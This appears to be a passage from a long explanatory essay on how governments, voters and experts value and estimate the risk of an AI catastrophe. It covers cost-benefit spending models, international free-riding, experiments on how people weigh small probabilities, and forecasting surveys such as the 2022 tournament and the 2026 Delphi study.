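Jones valued the typical American's remaining life at $10 million, about 180 years of average consumption, and gave no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1% in 65% of them and zero in 33%. Gilson (2026) noted in an interview with Jones that 1% of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

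The next table shows what happens to the 15.8% when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Baseline value | Spending if lower | Spending if higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending | 1% | 8.3% (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
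| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 16.9% (at 5) | 10.2% (at 20) |
| Future generations counted | 0 | n/a | 29.5% (at 1) |

Counting a single future generation raises the amount worth spending the most, while assuming that money can remove a smaller share of the risk lowers it the most. More effective spending can raise or lower the amount, because it gives more reason to spend but also means a smaller budget is enough.

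The headline percentages look too high given the model's inputs. In the baseline, spending lowers each person's chance of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. But spending 15.8% of a GDP per person of $85,000 for ten years would cost about $134,000. This mismatch seems to arise because Jones measures spending as a share of a whole decade's income but values life in years of income. If both were measured against annual income, even the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth of safety, and spending would be worthwhile only if the risk were above roughly 2.4% or spending reduced it more effectively than Jones assumed.

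Spending on prevention might well work better than Jones's formula implies. Under the formula, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assumed that the same sum, spread over several dangers, would reduce risk by more than twenty times as much. Neither assumption comes from data, and the difference between them matters far more than whether a life is valued at $7 million or $14 million.

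### Why one state accepts more risk than all states would

These calculations cover one country's costs and benefits, but an AI catastrophe could kill people everywhere. Suppose a country is deciding whether to build an AI system that would bring the world a total gain *G* and, with probability *p*, a total loss *L*. The country would keep a share *g* of the gain and bear a share *s* of the loss.

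All states together benefit if *G* > *pL*, which means *p* < *G*/*L*.

The state that builds the system benefits if *gG* > *p* × *sL*, which means *p* < (*g*/*s*) × (*G*/*L*).

The state will therefore accept a risk up to *g*/*s* times the highest that all states would accept together. If it has one twentieth of the world's people and keeps 80% of the gain, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.05, or 16.

Suppose the system would bring a gain of $16 trillion but might kill all 8 billion people, valued at $2 million each, for a loss of $16,000 trillion. All states acting together would accept a risk of up to 0.1%. The single state would gain $12.8 trillion and could lose $800 trillion, so it would accept a risk of up to 1.6%. At a risk of 1%, it would go ahead because its expected loss would be only $8 trillion, even though the expected loss for the whole world would be $160 trillion, ten times the total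 gain. The state would ignore 76 million expected deaths elsewhere because it would count only the 4 million among its own people.

The same problem reduces spending on prevention, since a state that pays the full cost receives only part of the benefit. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion project that cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The project would be worth $646 billion to the United States, which is too little to justify paying for it alone. The economist Judith Chevalier notes in *Existential AI risk* (2025), a reply to Jones, that European estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half the American ones. On that basis, the project would be worth roughly $440 billion to the 450 million people of the European Union, so the combined benefit would exceed the cost.

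Chevalier also looked at what governments have spent to prevent a global disaster. By her rough estimate, the United States spent $3 billion on asteroid defence and lowered the chance of losing its population over ten years by 12 in a million. That values an American life at about $750,000, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's approach would suggest. Europe spent less per person, and other countries spent almost nothing. The calculation includes only American lives, so American spending cannot be this low because the United States ignored the benefit to foreigners. Chevalier suggested that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may struggle to understand low probabilities.

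### The tragedy of the uncommons

The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener offered an explanation for this kind of neglect in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016). In the "tragedy of the commons", many people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery, because each keeps their whole catch but bears only part of the damage. Communities can learn from repeated losses and agree on limits, but they have no such experience of a rare global catastrophe, so people misjudge and mismanage the risk.

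Wiener identified three causes. The first, which he called the "unavailability heuristic", is that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a catastrophe that has never happened. The second is mass numbing, in which people's concern does not keep pace with the number of possible deaths. The third is underdeterrence, in which the threat of punishment or lawsuits has too little effect, for example when a disaster would leave no court to hear the case and no company to pay damages.

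Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for precaution than uncertainty is. Governments are uncertain about many ordinary hazards, but they can correct their mistakes after a few accidents. They may not get a second chance after a global catastrophe. Like Sunstein, Wiener warns that a precaution can itself create a catastrophic risk.

Unlike the calculation with *g* and *s*, Wiener's argument would apply even to a single world government. A treaty can make states take account of harm to foreigners, but governments that underestimate the risk have little reason to sign one.

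### Guesses, forgone benefits and rivals

Critics can reasonably object that these sums rest on guesses. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calls the probabilities of both doom and abundance from AI "highly uncertain". The US Environmental Protection Agency made a similar argument in January 2026, when it stopped putting a monetary value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. Robinson replied that leaving out an uncertain benefit encourages people to treat it as zero. The agency had estimated that one rule on fine particles would bring benefits of over $22 billion in 2032, against costs of about $590 million. Newsday reported that Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the American system for valuing health risks, called it "unprecedented" to value lives saved at zero.

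Researchers have no record of AI catastrophes, or of safety spending that prevented them, to study as they study the effect of air pollution on death rates. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government needs to know only whether the benefit exceeds a low threshold. Jones tries many different inputs, although their ranges are guesses too. The threshold argument is persuasive for a budget of $10 billion, which would have to lower the risk by only 1 in 65,000 to be worthwhile. It is much weaker for a budget of several percent of GDP, where the result depends on how much the spending reduces the risk.

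Slowing AI down could also delay cures and economic growth. In slides, Jones (2025) summarised this trade-off using an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. People who value each doubling of consumption equally would accept a 33% chance of death. People whose enjoyment of extra consumption fades faster would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even they would accept about 25%, because it makes no difference to them whether cancer or AI kills them.

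Jones's spending model avoids this conflict by assuming that companies will develop AI anyway. Shulman and Thornley likewise propose research instead of a ban, and accept that very cautious regulation could deprive people of better medicines. Larger benefits would raise the level of risk acceptable to one state and to the world, but the state would still accept 16 times as much risk as the world unless the gains were shared more widely. If cures spread so freely that the state kept only one twentieth of the gain, it would accept no more risk than the world.

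A state may also expect its rival to build the system whether or not it does so itself. Jones described AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing but all end up worse off than if none had raced. States can face the same dilemma. Suppose two states of equal size can each build the system from the example above. If only one builds it, the risk is 1%. If both do, they split the $12.8 trillion, but their haste raises the risk to 1.5%. The table shows one state's expected result in trillions of dollars, ignoring the small gains that reach other countries.

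| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State abstains | 0 | −8 |
| State builds | +4.8 | −5.6 |

Building is better for the state whatever its rival does, yet both states lose $5.6 trillion if both build and nothing if both abstain. Supporters of international action conclude that the states need an agreement that each can verify. Jones pointed to the treaties and institutions that control nuclear weapons, though he thought AI might be harder to contain because many more people could have access to it.

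Some doubt that states would cooperate. Chevalier warned that some states might leave others to pay for safety research, or respond to American restraint by taking more risks. Disagreement about the danger makes cooperation harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments on climate cooperation in which players contributed too little when they did not know what level of damage would trigger a catastrophe. To address this, Mengesha proposes a public register in which companies and governments state in advance what they would do if particular warning signs appeared.

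Even a perfectly enforced agreement between the two rivals might not protect everyone else. If the risk when both build were 0.7% instead of 1.5%, each would expect to gain $6.4 trillion and lose $5.6 trillion, so both would prefer to build. The world's expected loss would be $112 trillion, seven times the total gain, and most of it would fall on countries that had no part in the decision.

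## Experiments on how people and politicians treat small probabilities

Under an expected-loss rule, a 1% chance of disaster justifies ten times as much spending as a 0.1% chance of the same disaster. People rarely choose this way in experiments. They pay too much to remove some small risks and ignore others altogether, depending on how they learned about the risk, whether they have anything to compare it with and how much it frightens them. Most participants have been students or members of the public, so the results apply to ministers and officials only by inference.

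### When people read the odds

For *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford with no special training in decision theory. Each student compared gambles, such as a 5% chance of losing $100, with a list of certain losses, to find the certain loss they considered as bad as each gamble. For the 5% chance of losing $100, the median equivalent was a certain loss of $8, more than the expected loss of $5. For a 95% chance, it was $84, less than the expected loss of $95.

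Tversky and Kahneman described this pattern by replacing each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*), which measures how strongly an outcome influences a choice:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

If *g* is 1, the weight equals the probability. Lower values of *g* inflate small probabilities and shrink large ones. The median student had a *g* of 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. With a *g* of 0.69, the student treats a 1% chance of a loss roughly as if it were 4%.

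| Probability of a loss | Decision weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 17.0% |
| 50% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 94.5% |

Tversky and Kahneman said the formula fits well only between 5% and 95%, and the answers at 1% were erratic, so the experiment doesn't show that officials who read about a 1% risk from AI will overreact to it fourfold. The median student equated a 1% chance of losing $200 with a certain loss of $3, and a 1% chance of losing $400 with a certain loss of $14. Their full model predicts about $5 and $10. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them entirely. The formula gives a one-in-a-million risk a weight about 72 times its true probability, but no student faced a choice involving a risk that small.

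The losses were also imaginary, since every student received a flat $25. The students saw exact odds, whereas a minister considering AI has to choose between experts who disagree about them.

### When people learn from experience

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), found the opposite error. They gave six problems to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa, each of whom answered three. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click them as often as they liked to sample outcomes before making one choice for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32. The certain loss was slightly better on average, and 64% of the students who read the odds chose it, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

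The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. In all six, the difference went in the direction expected if the samplers gave rare events too little weight, and it was statistically significant in five.

One reason is that students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 clicks across the two buttons. A person who clicks seven times on a button with a 10% chance of a loss has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. In the problem above, all 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its probability implied chose the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often. Students also relied more on recent clicks, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of their samples predicted 75% of their choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

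Both findings can therefore be true. People who read the odds cannot overlook the rare event, while people who rely on experience have often never seen it. Researchers disagree about whether this fully explains the gap. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, report that Fox and Hadar attributed the gap to bad luck in sampling in 2006. Barron and Ursino think that is only part of the explanation.

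Officials both read reports about possible catastrophes and live through year after year without one. If a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a minister who serves for ten years has a 99% chance of never seeing one. In other experiments, people knew the odds and at first preferred a certain loss of 1 to a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, but they switched to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds. If officials react in the same way, a written warning about AI will have the most influence when it is new and less with each uneventful year. This is an extrapolation, because Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare.

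### One in 100,000 or one in 10 million

People can read a probability without grasping how small it is. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman gave people information about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant. According to Cass Sunstein's summary of some of the results in his essay *Probability Neglect* (2002), the average amount people would pay for insurance did not differ between risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million, and was roughly the same for risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

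Each person saw only one of these probabilities and had nothing to compare it with. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people need a lot of context to distinguish between low probabilities, including comparisons with familiar risks such as dying in a car accident. A single figure for the risk from AI would probably not help ministers much, even if it were right.

Seeing two probabilities side by side helps people take account of the difference between them, but not enough. Sunstein cites a survey in which people would pay only 20% more to reduce their risk of a serious injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000, although the larger reduction is three times as valuable.

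Perfors and Van Dam (2018), in *Human decision making in black swan situations*, tested much smaller probabilities than most experiments. They gave 519 Americans between 3,000 and 7,000 points, worth 10 cents per thousand, and offered them a choice between a riskier option with a larger gain and a safer one with a smaller gain. When the safer option carried no risk, people slightly preferred it. When it carried a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everything, most people chose the riskier one, although its chance of this was fifteen times as high. People seemed to notice whether a risk existed but not how large it was. The number of points they stood to lose also made little difference.

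Ministers often face this kind of choice, since every realistic AI policy leaves some risk. If they reason as these participants did, they will treat two policies as equally dangerous and choose the one with the larger economic benefit, even if it is fifteen times as likely to end in disaster. However, ministers have analysts to point out the difference, and they spend longer on a decision than the participants, who completed a ten-minute online task for an average bonus of 82 cents.

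Many people treat a risk as zero once it seems small enough. In *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger offered people insurance against large but very unlikely losses. Many would pay nothing, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those who would pay offered more. Expert disagreement about AI might therefore make some officials more cautious, though the experiment tested insurance buyers, not governments.

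The unit used to state a risk can make it seem small enough to ignore. Sunstein describes a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that chance is about 1%. According to the research review *High Stakes Decision Making*, chemical firms also ignored the risk of an accident like the 1984 Bhopal disaster because they considered it so unlikely.

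### When fear matters more than the odds

Sunstein used the term probability neglect for people's tendency to focus on how bad an outcome would be and think too little about how likely it is, especially when their emotions are strong. His clearest evidence came from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine facing either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock, and say how much they would pay to avoid it.

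| Outcome to avoid | Median payment at a 1% chance | Median payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid the penalty when it was almost certain, but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock.

Sunstein then asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student considered a risk of either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000 and read either a plain description of the cancer or a gruesome one. With the plain description, the tenfold higher risk raised the average payment from $71 to $194. With the gruesome one, it rose from $133 to $241. The increase was proportionally smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, the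 tenfold higher risk only about doubled the average payment, which is the firmer result.

Other studies described in the essay compared people's reactions to nuclear waste and to radon, a natural radioactive gas that causes much less outrage. People found nuclear waste far more threatening than radon when the stated risk was identical. Outrage affected their reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk did.

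These experiments suggest that a vivid account of an AI catastrophe could win support for expensive precautions whether its probability was 1% or 0.001%. Sunstein expected the effect to reach governments through public demand for regulation, but the experiments measured only what individuals would pay or how they felt. His exception for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities is also relevant to AI, because ignoring a well-established figure for arsenic is a clearer mistake than ignoring a disputed one for AI.

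### Experiments on elected politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave the same decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to people outside politics. The politicians, who make risky decisions for a living, were as prone to common errors as the other participants, or more so. They were more likely to continue with a project because they had already spent money on it, and more attached to whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. Their willingness to take risks also depended heavily on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or as losses.

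In the task on past spending, Sheffer and colleagues asked participants to vote on whether to extend a small loan programme. A government that has spent billions on AI data centres faces a similar temptation to continue if warning signs appear, though with far more money and many more advisers involved. Attachment to the status quo could work for or against caution, depending on the law. Doing nothing means accepting the risk if companies may release a system unless ministers object, but it prevents the release if ministers must approve each one.

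The study suggests that politicians make the usual mistakes despite holding office. But it did not measure how they weigh very small probabilities, so it cannot show whether they would overweight a 1-in-1,000 risk from AI or ignore it.

Expertise and skill with numbers may not protect people from making inconsistent choices about risk. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices between bets on the stock market. For the second choice, they removed a $25,000 prize that both bets had paid under the same conditions. This should not have affected which bet was better, but 53% switched from the safer bet to the riskier one. *Objective numeracy exacerbates framing effects from decision-making under political risk* (Fitz, Stecuła and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,813 American adults about the 2023 negotiations over the US debt ceiling. People who were better with numbers reacted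 more strongly to whether a choice involved gains or losses.

### Why voters give little reward for preparedness

Elections can discourage politicians from preparing for disasters even if they weigh the probabilities correctly. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with records of natural disasters and government spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness was worth about $15 in future damage avoided.

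This study was observational, so communities that received more relief or preparedness money may have differed in ways that also affected their votes. But the result fits the experiments on learning from experience, since voters see relief cheques but not the floods that preparedness prevents.

The incentive may be weaker still for AI. Floods return often enough for a town to notice that its new defences worked, whereas a government that prevented an AI catastrophe might never be able to prove it. But some precautions against AI misuse, such as better cybersecurity, also reduce everyday harms that voters notice. Ministers could more easily win credit for these precautions than for measures that help only in a catastrophe.

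### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics have argued that focusing on extinction diverts attention from the harm AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or to read none. They then rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

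Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The same headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People in the second experiment rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, just short of significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance.

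Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the two as having about the same impact if they occurred. Someone who thinks of existential risk as high impact but low probability would expect existential harms to get much higher impact ratings. The ten-point scale may partly explain the similarity, since a person who gives misinformation an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher. The finding also resembles Perfors and Van Dam's result that participants paid little attention to how much they could lose.

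Advocates of stronger AI rules have drawn a practical lesson from findings like these. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises more when messages discuss jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Some of the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI, so they have an interest in learning which messages work and in the policies those messages promote.

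In *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, Mandel (2023) examined forecasts and opinion surveys and found that experts and non-experts both considered AI more likely than nuclear war or climate change to cause human extinction or a global catastrophe. People who believe this can still worry more about losing their jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi ran their experiments between February and June 2024 and measured opinions immediately after participants read a single set of headlines. Participants could express concern about every risk without having to choose between them. Legislators have limited time and money, so a bill on loss of control over AI could still delay one on biased hiring software, even if every member cared about both.

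## Surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe

In most of these experiments, researchers told people the odds. Nobody can tell ministers the odds of an AI catastrophe, so their advisers often rely on AI experts and skilled forecasters. Since 2022, researchers have asked more than 3,000 such people to estimate the probability. Many of the estimates fit the official description of the risk as low probability, but many are too high to fit it. The estimates differ partly because the questions define catastrophe differently and cover different periods.

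### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 80 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and then revised them. Because forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time, the institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

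One question in the tournament was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report the range of answers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They oppose using such figures in policy but consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind.

| Group | A quarter answered below | Median | A quarter answered above |
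|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Both medians count as a "remote chance" on the scale that British intelligence analysts use. With eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' median still implies an expected loss of about 30 million lives, and the AI experts' median implies about 240 million.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views over four months of discussion, despite the incentives.

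The experts were volunteers, and people already worried about extinction may have been more likely to join. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement work on such risks. About half the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Readers raised both points in response to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

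How researchers ask the question can matter even more. In a separate survey, college graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100. When the institute gave similar people examples of very unlikely events and asked for odds instead of a percentage, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute thought the effect on the tournament's participants was probably smaller, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to thinking about probabilities. Nobody had tested this in the tournament.

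### How the forecasts have fared

The institute has since checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. According to its report *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and those on three tests of AI ability, experts gave the outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

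That is a reason to be wary of the superforecasters' low figure, since anyone who thinks powerful AI is far away will see little danger from it this century. But their error about the speed of AI progress probably explains only part of the gap between them and the AI experts. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. The median among the 20 or so AI experts who answered rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure.

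The overall record also favours neither group. The two were about equally accurate on short-run questions in the experts' own fields. Both were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and carbon capture, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant relationship between a participant's accuracy so far and their estimate of long-term risk.

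### Researcher surveys and personal estimates

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The 5% is not directly comparable with the tournament experts' 3%, because the survey question covered a broader outcome and had no deadline.

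The mean is so much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large probabilities. If three advisers put a risk at 1%, 5% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 19%. A government that trusts all three equally should use the mean to calculate its expected loss, because the median would still be 5% even if the third adviser had said 6%. An official who quotes only the researchers' median therefore leaves out much of their concern.

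*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the survey's respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But people who answer a survey may differ from those who ignore it. In an extreme case of self-selection, people who chose to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard were asked a version of the same question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

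Individuals also publish their own estimates, often called p(doom), for "probability of doom". The table gives examples from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
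| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None stated |
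| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Under 0.01% | "Doom" | None stated |

Spread evenly over the years each forecast covers, Williams's figure is a 33% chance each year, while the superforecasters' median is about 1 in 20,000. The different periods alone don't explain this gap. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that anyone giving such a figure was "just making a wild guess", as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

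### The 2026 Delphi study

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. They worked from a common set of definitions, which should make their answers easier to interpret. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Each expert rated severity only for risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 severity ratings.

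For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. It also included eight other kinds of severe damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide or a global loss of privacy. The experts considered two scenarios, one in which governments and companies continued their existing practices ("business as usual") and one in which they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

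Under business as usual, the mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The next table gives some of the highest.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |
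| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These are panel averages, and individual experts differed sharply on the probability of the worst outcomes. For dangerous capabilities, the 95% confidence interval around the mean ran from 16.9% to 26.4%. For false information, the mean was 12.8% and the interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different panel might have put the mean below 10%.

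Combining the risks as if they were independent would be a mistake. Eighteen independent catastrophes, each with a 10% chance, would give an 85% chance of at least one, but these categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapons risk. Saeri and colleagues also warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not estimate the chance that at least one would occur.

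### A million deaths or $100 billion

The definition's two best-known thresholds, a loss of $100 billion and a million deaths, differ greatly in severity. At the American value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, and a million deaths would be a loss of $14.2 trillion. The financial threshold is also less than a hundredth of what COVID-19 cost the United States.

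Losses from ordinary crime and unemployment can reach $100 billion without any disaster. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after a trial of the survey, because some existing risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage each year. Several experts still wrote that losses from AI-assisted fraud or cyberattacks exceeded a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, apparently dividing $100 billion by the five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, that would count as "catastrophic harm", even in a future that was good for society overall.

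The experts gave one probability for the whole top level, so their answers don't show how much of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks reflects deaths. An expert who saw a 20% chance of $100 billion in cybercrime losses and a 0.5% chance of a million deaths could give much the same answer as one who thought mass death far more likely. Inequality and unemployment, as well as environmental harm, also stayed above 10% with mitigation. Either could plausibly cost $100 billion by 2030, but it is much harder to see how AI's effect on jobs would kill a million people by then.

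The financial half therefore probably accounts for a large part of the result, though nobody can say how much. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They also note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. An official who cites the Delphi study as evidence of a 10% chance of mass death is misreading it. A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, separated deaths of more than 10% of humanity from smaller harms and from cybercrime losses.

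With mitigation, the number of risks above 10% fell from 18 to five, and all 24 remained above 5%. The experts thought that precautions would help, but the survey did not specify any, so one expert might have imagined stronger company security and another an international treaty. The panel also did not estimate what the precautions would cost, so the fall from 21.5% to 12% does not show how much safety a given budget buys, which is the number missing from Jones's spending model.

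### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates of extinction risk. They argue that a state must be able to justify restrictions to the people they burden, and that an estimate cannot justify them without a method behind it. They looked for such a method in past experience, in theory and in forecasters' track records.

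Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor find no suitable reference class for extinction from AI. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these helps much in predicting whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

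A good theory can make up for a lack of examples. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of how AI will develop and how governments will respond. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by comparing computers with the human brain, but this method requires doubtful assumptions and does not address loss of control.

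A forecaster's record is also a weak guide to tiny risks, because ordinary scores barely penalise people who exaggerate them. Suppose forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never reports less than 1%, so G reports a one-in-a-million risk as 10,000 times larger than it is. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, this habit affects only one question in a hundred and usually barely worsens G's score. Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that each forecaster would have to answer around 100 million questions before F was 95% certain to have the better score under a common logarithmic scoring rule.

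Their calculation assumes that F and G answer different questions, which adds much random variation. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, and only the 1,000 or so with true probabilities below 1% would matter. A very large tournament on rare events could therefore expose G, but it would not show that someone good at forecasting rare floods or coups was also good at forecasting extinction from AI.

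Narayanan and Kapoor suspect the published figures are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who reports 0% for an event that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster does better to choose a higher number.

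### What refusing a number implies

Many who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the estimates are poor. One reader replied under their essay that the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that the risk is negligible, yet the essay states with some confidence that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is tiny, but wanted them to check that the same policies would be adequate if it were large.

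A government also has to act on some view of the probability. The $100 billion measure in the earlier example was worth buying at any risk above 1 in 2,000. A government that weighs expected losses and rejects the measure is acting as though the risk is lower than that, even if it never writes down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves implied a rough limit, around 0.015%, for what counts as an optimistic estimate. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, cited a p(doom) of 15% as a sign of optimism, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to be optimistic.

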